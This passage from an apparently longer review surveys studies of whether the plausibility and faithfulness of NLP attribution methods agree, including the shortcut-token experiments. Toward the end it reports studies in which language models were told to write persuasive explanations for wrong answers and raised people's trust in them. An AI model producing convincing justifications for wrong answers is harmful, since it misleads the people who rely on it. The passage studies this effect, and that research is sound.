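The team measured plausibility with mean average precision (MAP), which is the AUPRC under the step rule, averaged over texts. To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded how well the model still classified the texts. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower score is better because it means the model's performance fell sooner.

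These are the results for BERT on e-SNLI, on a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, and on Movie Reviews:

| Method | e-SNLI: MAP | e-SNLI: area | Tweets: MAP | Tweets: area | Reviews: MAP | Reviews: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient, L2 | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.774 | 37.0 | 0.193 | 50.2 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.726 | 39.3 | 0.189 | 49.5 |
| Saliency, average | 0.614 | 38.0 | 0.725 | 39.2 | 0.187 | 49.3 |
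| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.710 | 52.2 | 0.091 | 69.0 |
| Shapley values | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.716 | 53.0 | 0.168 | 65.8 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.745 | 42.2 | 0.127 | 59.0 |
| InputXGradient, average | 0.356 | 57.0 | 0.620 | 55.5 | 0.118 | 64.5 |
| Guided backpropagation, average | 0.340 | 53.4 | 0.589 | 57.6 | 0.109 | 67.7 |
| Random | 0.297 | 56.1 | 0.573 | 56.5 | 0.079 | 49.3 |

These results are the best evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can go together. InputXGradient with the L2 norm ranks first on both measures for e-SNLI and the tweets. The plausibility and faithfulness rankings of the eight methods correlate at 0.71 on e-SNLI, 0.88 on the tweets and 0.83 on the reviews.

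But the top three methods all use the same gradients and score nearly the same, so they are closer to one method than to three. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between this group and the rest, and from two averaged methods that do badly on almost everything. On the reviews, none of the eight methods is more faithful than random scores, so agreement about their order there means little. The Shapley result on e-SNLI may also be a copying error, since it is identical to the random one, including its standard deviation.

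The rankings agree less well for the CNN, with correlations of 0.54 on e-SNLI, 0.52 on the tweets and 0.13 on the reviews. On the reviews, LIME agrees best with people (a MAP of 0.125, against 0.115 for saliency with the L2 norm), but saliency is more faithful (49.0 against 59.1, where lower is better). On the tweets, averaged guided backpropagation has a MAP of 0.501, which is worse than random, while Shapley values reach 0.789. But guided backpropagation is much more faithful (44.9 against 64.7).

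Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with people and faithfulness to the model are separate properties. But they base this on differences between kinds of network, and the rankings of methods for BERT alone would have suggested a closer link.

On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found in *ERASER* that LIME was both more plausible and more faithful than gradients, while Atanasova and colleagues found gradients ahead on both measures. The two studies used different networks and different faithfulness tests. In both, the more plausible method was also the more faithful one.

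### Testing faithfulness with translations

Deleting or masking words produces texts unlike those the model learned from, so its confidence may fall just because the text is unusual. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, propose a test that leaves the text intact. They give a multilingual model the same sentence pair in English and in another language, and check whether a method gives matching words similar scores. If the English version has "8pm" and the German "20 Uhr", they add the scores of "20" and "Uhr" and compare the sum with the score of "8pm". They measure a method's faithfulness as the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

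They tested 13 versions of eight methods: the six that Atanasova and colleagues had compared, Integrated Gradients, and layer activation, which scores a token by the values inside one layer of the network. The table gives some of the results when the methods explain the model's top prediction:

| Method | Agreement with people (MAP) | Consistency across languages | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
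| Saliency, L2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.316 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.316 |
| InputXGradient, L2 | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.633 | 0.610 | 0.310 |
| Occlusion | 0.547 | 0.148 | 0.290 |
| Shapley values | 0.522 | 0.228 | 0.291 |
| Layer activation, L2 | 0.437 | 0.697 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.042 | 0.297 |

Zaman and Belinkov found that different methods perform best for plausibility and for faithfulness. But InputXGradient, the most consistent method across languages, scores only 0.002 below the top methods for plausibility, so a researcher who chose it would lose practically nothing on either measure.

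Layer activation is a much better example of the two rankings disagreeing. It comes second for consistency but agrees with people less than occlusion or Shapley values do. The plausibility and consistency rankings have a correlation of 0.57 across all 13 versions, and 0.79 without the two versions of layer activation.

However, consistency across languages is an incomplete test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose work inspired the test, argue that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. But a consistent method can also be unfaithful. One that always gave the highest scores to the rarest words, for example, would probably be quite consistent between English and German while revealing nothing about the model. Layer activation may be consistent for a similar reason, since its scores don't depend on which answer the model chose.

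When comprehensiveness is the measure of faithfulness, saliency and guided backpropagation (both with the L2 norm) rank first for both plausibility and faithfulness. But comprehensiveness scores barely differ between methods, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for consistency across languages. Zaman and Belinkov attribute this to the unnatural texts that deletion creates. They also argue that deletion tests unfairly favour the methods they class as perturbation-based (occlusion and Shapley values), which also alter the input.

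The study also used different models and data for the two properties. The faithfulness scores come from multilingual models on translated sentence pairs, and the plausibility scores come from an English BERT model on e-SNLI. Some of the differences between the rankings could therefore come from the models or the data.

### Evidence that the two go together

Lu and Ma (2024) argue in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* that researchers can improve both properties at once. They applied six explanation methods to BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, using film review sentences from SST-2, short requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) and newsgroup posts. The methods were LIME, Shapley values, two gradient methods and two based on attention.

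Shapley values and LIME were generally the most faithful. For BERT on the newsgroup posts, Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.89 and LIME 0.69, while the other four methods ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. These two methods shared over 60% of their top four words with the reference on SST-2 and SNIPS, and they also overlapped with it more than the other methods did on the newsgroup posts.

GPT-4 supplied that reference, ranking the words in each text by how much they contributed to the label. To check its rankings, Lu and Ma compared them with one researcher's on 74 to 86 texts per model and dataset, and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. That is good agreement, but the researcher's habits may not be typical, and GPT-4 may share tendencies with other language models.

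The 60% overlap is also less impressive than it sounds, because the texts average only 7 to 9 words. In "something the true film buff will enjoy", for example, four words picked at random from the seven would match 57% of GPT-4's top four on average. When Lu and Ma compared full rankings instead of the top four words, the correlations between the methods and GPT-4 were weak overall.

GPT-4's word rankings did surprisingly well as explanations of models it had never examined. Removing the words it picked from the newsgroup posts gave a comprehensiveness of 0.58 for BERT, better than every method except Shapley values and LIME. For RoBERTa, its score of 0.57 was level with LIME's. If a model has learned the task properly, the words that matter to a reader will often affect the model's predictions too, so a plausible explanation can be faithful even when it was produced without any information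 about the model.

The study shows that a method can do well on both plausibility and faithfulness, which answers the question in its title. It is weaker evidence that researchers can use plausibility to identify the most faithful method, since much of the overlap with GPT-4 on the short texts could be due to chance.

### When a language model marks its own reasons

A language model can also list the words behind its answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared such self-explanations with LRP's highlights and with human rationales in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, an earlier version of their study with the climate claims. They used Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral, and asked for an explanation only when the model had answered correctly.

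One task was to classify film review sentences in English, Danish and Italian. The other was to detect signs of forced labour in long news articles. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa between self-explanations and human rationales across the four models:

| Task | Kappa with human rationales |
|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | 0.53 to 0.60, except Mixtral (0.32 to 0.35) |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.24 to 0.44 |
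| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.06 to 0.16 |

LRP's kappa with the same rationales was around zero on the forced labour articles and at most slight on the film reviews, so the self-explanations were much more plausible on most tasks. The gap varied by task, perhaps because words such as "sexual" and "harassment" are easy to recognise as signs of violence, while abuse of vulnerability has no such obvious vocabulary.

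The advantage largely disappeared when Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness. They masked the words in each explanation and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Masking self-explanations, LRP's highlights or human rationales had broadly similar effects. The most faithful of the three varied with the task and the model, and on the articles about overtime, the human rationales were more faithful than Mistral's own explanations.

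A large difference in plausibility can therefore come with almost no difference in faithfulness. But the faithfulness test had trouble distinguishing the explanations, for reasons that had little to do with their quality. For example, LRP often gave its highest scores to words in the instruction, such as the definition of a sign of forced labour, which limits the effect of masking words in the article. A second version of LRP, which explains why the model gave its answer rather than the alternative, did not consistently change plausibility or faithfulness.

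Rationale length is another problem, because masking a large share of a text can lower a model's confidence even if the words are poorly chosen. Brandl and Eberle kept LRP's highlights as long as the human rationales. For film reviews, they also gave the models a maximum number of words to list. Without that limit, the models had returned about 80% of the words. They set no limit for the forced labour articles, and Llama 3 marked 23% of the tokens as evidence for abuse of vulnerability, while people marked about 5%.

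### What newer studies add

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, asked whether the explanations that agree best with people are also the most faithful, rather than ranking methods. They used about 400 e-SNLI texts for each of three language models, GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, and kept the top 20% of tokens as the rationale.

The faithfulness test compares each rationale with 50 random selections of the same length. A rationale's win rate is the share of those selections that preserve less of the model's original prediction than it does. If a rationale beats 46 of the 50, its win rate is 92%.

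IOU with the human rationale had practically no correlation with the win rate (less than 0.04 in either direction for all three models). With 400 texts, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so any relation is likely to be small. However, the scores for single texts are noisy, because keeping 20% of a 20-token text leaves four tokens, and one different pick can change the IOU a lot.

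This result is consistent with methods ranking similarly on plausibility and faithfulness. Suppose one method averages an IOU of 0.50 and a win rate of 80%, and another averages 0.30 and 60%. The first is better on both measures, but each method's most plausible explanations could be no more faithful than its least plausible ones. A researcher could then use plausibility to choose between the methods, but not to decide which of the chosen method's explanations to trust.

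Basu and Chakraborty also found that the faithfulness ranking can depend on how researchers remove words. They either deleted the words outside the rationale or replaced them with words from other texts. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86% and gradients 84% with deletion. With replacement, gradients still had 83%, but attention fell to 43%, worse than random. If people found attention's highlights more convincing, their ranking would match the faithfulness ranking under deletion but clearly contradict it under replacement.

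The same study ran LIME, Integrated Gradients, attention and gradients on BERT. LIME preserved the model's prediction best on e-SNLI, as it had in *ERASER*. On a different set of film reviews, it came third of the four, well behind gradients.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) also found that LIME and two versions of SHAP did better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than deleting one word at a time, in tests that included e-SNLI. Masking words instead of deleting them made the scores worse but didn't change that ranking. Newer work with quite different models thus also finds that LIME has strong faithfulness on short sentence pairs, but that doesn't extend to longer texts.

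The gaze experiments add another warning, since word rarity matched human readers quite well but did badly on a faithfulness test.

This evidence does not justify assuming that the most plausible method is also the most faithful, or that a method people like must be misleading them. The plausibility and faithfulness rankings agree most often when some methods are poor on both measures, and they are least helpful for choosing among the good ones.

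| Study | Methods compared | Do the rankings agree? |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Attention, gradients, LIME | Same winner on two datasets, different winners on three |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Nine versions of six methods | Largely for BERT, only partly for the CNN |
| Zaman and Belinkov | 13 versions of eight methods | Partly, but the two scores come from different models |
| Lu and Ma | Six methods | The same two methods do well on both, with GPT-4 as the reference |
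| Brandl and Eberle | Self-explanations and LRP | No: plausibility differs greatly, faithfulness hardly at all |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Individual explanations, not methods | No relation between the two scores across texts |

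## Why do plausibility and faithfulness scores come apart?

Take an invented example. A sentiment model has learned from reviews in which critics nearly always praise films by a director called Marsh. It reads "Marsh has made a warm, funny film" and gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.95. A person would mark "warm" and "funny" as the reasons. These are the scores for two possible explanations:

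| Explanation | IOU with the human rationale | Confidence after deleting it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| "warm", "funny" | 1 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The faithful explanation gets the worst possible plausibility score, and the unfaithful one gets the best. Both scores are correct, because the model relies on something that people don't consider a reason. But a researcher who sees only the scores can't be sure of that, since they can also diverge when the annotator left out evidence or the deletion test gave a wrong result.

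### When the model uses different evidence

Real models do pick up names in this way. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on film review sentences. The classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. "Spielberg" had a large positive weight, and "Seagal", an actor in martial-arts films, counted more heavily towards "negative" than "failure" did. Anyone can read the weights of such a model directly, so "Seagal" is a faithful explanation even though few people would mark it as evidence.

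Larger networks have no such list of weights, and a correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" often goes with the label "contradiction". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether models relied on such patterns. It used a language model to rewrite texts to remove the pattern but keep the correct label, then measured how much the classifier's probability changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, the study found no pattern that the models relied on.

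Two models trained on the same data can rely on different parts of the input to reach their answers. An attribution method may therefore describe both BERT and RoBERTa correctly even if BERT's highlights match human rationales less well than RoBERTa's.

An explanation may also describe a model badly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to one film review sentence and one BERT model. A gradient method gives "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and another gradient method give it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

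### What human rationales leave out

Carton and colleagues evaluated human rationales with the tests that researchers normally apply to a model's explanations. They used six datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa. The human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, their average comprehensiveness was only between about 0.3 and 0.5.

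Four of Carton and colleagues' examples show different problems. They subtract sufficiency from 1 so that higher is better, but the table uses the earlier definition, in which a small fall in confidence is good.

| Text | What people marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 | Evidence without the album's title | 0.224 | 0.995 |
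| Abusive comment with two insults | One insult | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| A man "sits" on a couch; the man is "laying" down on it | "sits", "laying" | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| "makes sense . have a good one ." | Nothing | 0.000 | 0.029 |

In the first two rows, the annotator left something out. The album's title was necessary, because a release date alone doesn't identify what was released, so the model loses nearly all its confidence when given only the rationale. The second insult was redundant, so marking only one gives perfect sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness.

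To find out how common each problem is, Carton and colleagues removed random tokens from the human rationales, 5% at a time, and tracked both scores. They read the resulting curves like this:

| As tokens leave the rationale | Comprehensiveness worsens fast | Comprehensiveness worsens slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency worsens fast | Brief: every token matters by itself | Dependent: the tokens only work together |
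| Sufficiency worsens slowly | Redundant: several tokens do the same job | Irrelevant: many tokens do nothing |

Rationales in Movie Reviews, WikiAttack and SST were redundant. Those in e-SNLI and MultiRC were mostly dependent, which makes sense for MultiRC because answering its questions requires several sentences. Both scores worsened quickly for FEVER. Carton and colleagues call this a sign of irrelevance, but by their own scheme it should mean that the rationales are brief.

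Redundancy matters most when comparing faithfulness with plausibility. In the review that says "great" twice, highlighting both instances raises comprehensiveness but lowers overlap with the rationale of a person who marked only one. Incomplete marking doesn't always lead to low comprehensiveness, though. Nobody told the Movie Reviews annotators to mark everything, yet their rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets for RoBERTa.

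### When the deletion test is wrong

The "sits" and "laying" example is harder to blame on the annotator. Those two words express the contradiction, but RoBERTa's confidence drops sharply when it is given only them. Carton and colleagues suggest that the model hasn't learned the rule they expected. However, a comprehensiveness of 0.999 means the model depended on at least one of the two words in the full sentences. Perhaps it handles two bare verbs poorly because they are so unlike the sentence pairs it was trained on.

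*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) provides evidence that this is a general problem. For an instruction-tuned version of the language model Gemma, texts with erased or masked words often counted as unlike its normal inputs, whereas texts in which another model had replaced the same words with natural alternatives did not.

The polite comment in the last row shows a different fault. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for such default answers by measuring how far the model's confidence falls when it sees no text at all:

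empty-text fall = m(x) − m(empty text)

Dividing comprehensiveness and sufficiency by this drop puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and values outside that range are clipped. The rationale for the polite comment is empty, so its corrected sufficiency is 0.029 / 0.029 = 1, the worst possible score.

The correction changes some of the main results. Before it, keeping only the human rationale hurt RoBERTa more than logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets, as if human reasons suited the weaker models better. Afterwards, this trend disappears. An invented case shows how that can happen:

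| Model | Full text | Rationale only | Empty text | Sufficiency | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Confident | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The rationale preserves half of each model's confidence above its default, but the confident model's confidence falls by a larger amount. The correction isn't perfect. Logistic regression still gets very high scores on SST because its probabilities there are often between 0.5 and 0.7, so the correction divides by very small numbers.

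A model's confidence can fall without its answers getting worse. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 0.15 on average when it was given only the human rationales, but its accuracy rose. On e-SNLI, confidence fell by 0.23 and accuracy fell too. When Carton and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa on rationales alone, it did significantly better on e-SNLI rationales than the model trained on full texts. So some of the drop on e-SNLI probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than missing evidence.

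Retraining can't fix the faithfulness score, however. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that researchers can't learn anything about the model they wanted to explain by testing a retrained one. If the retrained model still does well after they remove the highlighted words, either the explanation was unfaithful or the data contained the same evidence elsewhere.

### Faithfulness tests that disagree

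If two tests of faithfulness rank explanations differently, a plausibility ranking can't match both. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Four explanations of one model's output were ranked by sufficiency and by the share of top-ranked tokens that had to be deleted before the model changed its answer. LIME came last on sufficiency and first on the deletion test, while the method that explains an output by deleting one word at a time had the opposite result.

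Chan and colleagues also checked how often each test rates a real method's explanation above random scores. For BERT, comprehensiveness did so in 77% of pairs, sufficiency in 74% and the answer-changing test in 68%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the real explanations were probably poor, so a test was not necessarily wrong when it failed to rate one higher. Default answers also affect the answer-changing test, because a model that already gives its default answer may never switch, whatever researchers delete.

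Faithfulness measures also disagree with each other on written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two such measures gave opposite results for 48% of ECQA explanations on average. Two unrelated yes/no measures that each passed half the explanations would disagree about 50% of the time.

Jain and Wallace checked whether attention weights ranked tokens in the same order as established attribution methods. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether those methods agree with one another by comparing LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and two versions of SHAP. The two versions of SHAP approximate the same quantity, but on SST-2 they had a Kendall's tau of only 0.04 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, compared with 0.81 for an LSTM. A new method that matched one version perfectly on DistilBERT would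 look unfaithful if the researcher had chosen the other as the standard.

Tau compares the whole ranking of words, so it exaggerates disagreement about the words that matter. For one example sentence, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average tau was 0.01. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement between methods to evaluate attention. They suggest having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but that would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

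#### Noise or different questions?

Random error in either score pulls their correlation towards zero. If the errors are independent,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of plausibility × reliability of faithfulness)

Reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. If two scores have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.60 between them would appear as 0.32. Faithfulness scores seem to contain such measurement noise. Carton and colleagues found that the faithfulness scores of the same human rationales kept changing during training even after a model's accuracy had settled.

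Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Assuming the same reliabilities, the correlations below 0.04 that Basu and Chakraborty found would still imply a true correlation below 0.08. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement between faithfulness tests comes from the tests checking different claims, not from noise, so collecting more data wouldn't make them agree.

They also give a third explanation of their four-feature toy model. It correctly predicts how much the model's probability falls when any single feature is removed: 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. But because the features interact, it ranks last of the three explanations on both comprehensiveness (0.70) and sufficiency (0.95) when these are computed on its top two features.

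They describe a similar conflict in a refused loan application. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet fixing either of the unlisted problems would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed ones. Whether the notice is faithful depends on whether it is presented as dividing up responsibility or as identifying what would change the score most.

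Researchers can reduce noise by averaging over more texts and training runs, but they have to choose between the tests based on what they want to learn from the explanation.

### Better models without more overlap

Plausibility can also part from task performance. Heyen and colleagues, who found that LIME's overlap with human rationales barely changed with model size, also measured accuracy and comprehensiveness. These are the results for their smallest and largest models:

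| Dataset | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | IOU with human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 92.0% → 93.2% | 0.726 → 0.778 | 0.282 → 0.256 |
| CoS-E | 33.1% → 37.8% | 0.304 → 0.391 | 0.233 → 0.230 |

Accuracy and comprehensiveness rose with model size, but agreement with people didn't. A larger model could do better by using evidence that people don't mark, and LIME could be reporting that evidence correctly. The lack of improvement in agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that LIME's explanations don't match what the larger models do internally, though Heyen and colleagues see it as a sign of this. The rise in comprehensiveness fits better with LIME reporting the evidence correctly. Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is in tension with their interpretation, but they doubt the comprehensiveness measure itself.

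There are good reasons for plausibility and faithfulness scores to differ. Comprehensiveness was generally lower for neutral sentence pairs than for contradictions, probably because deleting words from a neutral pair often leaves another neutral pair. The faithfulness scores also aren't corrected for the model's output on an empty text, so larger models may score higher just because they are more confident. With 100 texts per dataset, the rise on e-SNLI could be due to chance. The accuracy gains are also small, so even if better models did reason more like people, this study might not have detected it.

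### Planting a known reason

The most direct way to separate these causes is to train a model to base its predictions on a reason the researchers already know. Bastings and colleagues did this by adding artificial examples to three datasets of film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, they inserted one of two made-up tokens into a text, and that token alone determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on the order of two tokens, or on one token only when another was also present.

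They then tested the models on new artificial examples. Those trained on data with the planted tokens got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. Nothing else in the texts could have indicated the answer, so the first group must have relied on the planted tokens.

The table shows what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top for BERT, using a single training run:

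| Method | SST-2, one token | SST-2, ordered pair | Long reviews, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The rows for LIME and Integrated Gradients use some of their better settings. Gradient × input ranks last here but found the single token every time in an LSTM, so we can't assume that a method that works on one network will work on another.

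Bastings and colleagues didn't compare the methods with human rationales, but the same design could do so. Researchers could plant different cues and see which scores change:

| What researchers plant or change | Result | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningless token | A method finds it but has low overlap with people | The model uses different evidence |
| A meaningless token | The faithfulness test prefers the human rationale | The test is wrong |
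| A phrase people would mark, placed in the text twice | Overlap rises when annotators mark both copies | The human rationale was incomplete |
| Natural rewording instead of deletion | The faithfulness ranking changes | Deletion created unusual texts |

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies a related idea to written explanations. It edits a model's knowledge so that researchers can tell which of two explanations should be faithful, then counts how often a faithfulness measure scores that one higher.

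Planted reasons are much simpler than real ones. A made-up token decides the label completely, whereas a director's name might only sway the prediction for a mixed review. So although a test that fails on planted tokens is hard to defend, passing doesn't rule out failure when a model combines many weak clues. Researchers could make the planted cues more realistic by having them predict the label only some of the time, then check the results against real patterns like those Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed in BERT.

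## What is a high plausibility score good for?

A high plausibility score suggests that people will readily accept an explanation. This is helpful if the explanation deserves acceptance but harmful otherwise, so researchers disagree about whether to try to raise the score.

### The case against aiming for plausibility

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem. People give explanations for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Someone who asks a model to explain a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it is right, even when it is. Rewarding a system for plausibility therefore works against the user. They add that when the answer is wrong, a persuasive justification makes an innocent mistake more like a lie.

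They also consider the objection that some faithful explanations are useless, and that a plausibility requirement would seem to rule them out. Suppose one part of a model highlights commas in positive reviews and full stops in negative ones, and a second part predicts the label from the punctuation. The highlights are faithful because the second part receives only them, but no reader would guess how they work. Something like this may happen in practice. When Jacovi and Goldberg gave a classifier only the positions of the highlighted words in SST-2 sentences, it predicted one model's decisions 62.8% of the time, against 50% for chance.

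They reply that the reader has misunderstood the highlight here. A reader who knows what the model did can judge whether it was sensible. They propose instead that the model first predict from the full text, then select some words and check that those words alone produce the same prediction. This guarantees that the highlight supports the prediction, though the model may also have used other evidence.

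*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) considers how the plausibility of explanations in explainable AI (XAI) affects decisions. In its example, doctors use a model that is right 90% of the time, and switching to a more plausible explanation method makes them accept another 5% of its predictions. If plausibility is unrelated to whether a prediction is right, a tenth of those extra acceptances are mistakes, so doctors accept wrong predictions in another 0.5% of cases.

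The other nine-tenths are correct, though, and the example doesn't count them. Whether the switch does harm depends on how good the doctors are without the model. Let h be their accuracy alone and m the model's accuracy, and suppose they use their own judgment whenever they reject a prediction. The conditions in Jin and colleagues' theorems then amount to this:

team accuracy = h + m(1 − h) × (share of right predictions accepted) − h(1 − m) × (share of wrong predictions accepted)

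The second term counts the cases where the model saves a doctor from a mistake, and the third counts those where it talks a doctor out of the right answer. With h = 0.80 and m = 0.90:

| Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 89.0% |
| 90% | 30% | 93.8% |

The switch in the example moves the team from the first row to the second and makes it slightly more accurate. If the doctors alone were right 95% of the time, the same switch would make the team slightly less accurate. In either case, the team can't be more accurate than its better member, which is Jin and colleagues' main result. For the team to do better than that, doctors have to accept right predictions more readily than wrong ones, as in the third row.

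The theorem assumes that acceptance depends only on the explanation. A doctor who recognises a wrong diagnosis will reject it however well the model explains it, so a real team could do better than the theorem allows. But it is still good practical advice for researchers to look for a gap in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. Overlap with rationales for the correct label is a bad way to measure that gap, because A2R+P, the method that highlighted "bad" and "ridiculous" while predicting "positive", would score well whether its predictions were right or wrong.

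Plausibility nevertheless remains a popular criterion. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020. Of the 181 papers in it that quantitatively tested a new explanation method, 62 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a more recent review, still lists plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls for explanations that are both plausible and faithful.

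The claim about interpretation is partly right. Jin and colleagues accept that familiar evidence makes an explanation easier to follow, but they don't think people need it to understand one. If a model distinguishes bees from flies by an unexpected part of the picture, a highlight alone may baffle people, but adding a written description of the highlighted part may prevent that.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further in defending plausibility. It argues that explanations should make sense in context, even if that means adding correct information that played no part in the model's output, because the users it studied never asked how the algorithm worked. This seems reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the subject. But perhaps users don't ask for the model's real reasons because they assume they are already getting them. *Sensible AI* (2022), which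 draws on research into how people make sense of events, argues that people who have a plausible explanation aren't inclined to look for the accurate one.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

How much harm plausible explanations do depends largely on whether they make people accept wrong answers. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked three language models to argue for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions from ECQA. They had picked wrong answers that were only slightly worse than the right ones. Crowdworkers rated how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after they read the explanation:

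| Source of explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant. GPT-4's answers had the lowest ratings both before and after raters saw the explanations, even though it looks by far the most persuasive. The first ratings should have been about the same for all three models, because no one had seen an explanation yet. Presumably the groups of raters differed, which makes the study weak evidence about which model persuades best.

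*Arguments that Alter Minds* included right answers too. It took 100 questions from two datasets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against a right and a wrong answer to each. People rated every answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely):

| Argument shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
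|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible, shrinking the gap between them by more than 40%. The paper suggests an explanation for the surprising drop for right answers: when people see someone argue that an obvious answer is "plausible", they suspect it is less certain than they thought. Showing arguments on both sides didn't restore the gap. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with its own raters, so part of the change may not be due to the arguments.

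In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in a model's answers, most of which were wrong and came with explanations written to persuade. When people said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. They trusted wrong answers less when they relied on their own knowledge or when the question was easy. The result for people relying on the explanation makes them look more gullible than they were overall, because someone who spotted an error would often have credited their own knowledge instead and so not been counted in that group.

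These studies don't show how often ordinary explanations mislead people, because the researchers told the models to argue for wrong answers. They do show that a good rating for an explanation is poor evidence that the answer is right, especially when the rater couldn't have answered the question alone. In the doctor example, a persuasive writer can get people to accept a larger share of the wrong predictions without improving anything else.

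### Using overlap to test the model

The same score can also test the model rather than the explanation method, provided the method is faithful. If a faithful method highlights only the director's name in "Marsh has made a warm, funny film", its IOU of 0 with the human rationale means that the model relies on the wrong part of the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related use for highlights in debugging, where a developer wants to know whether the model focused on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part.

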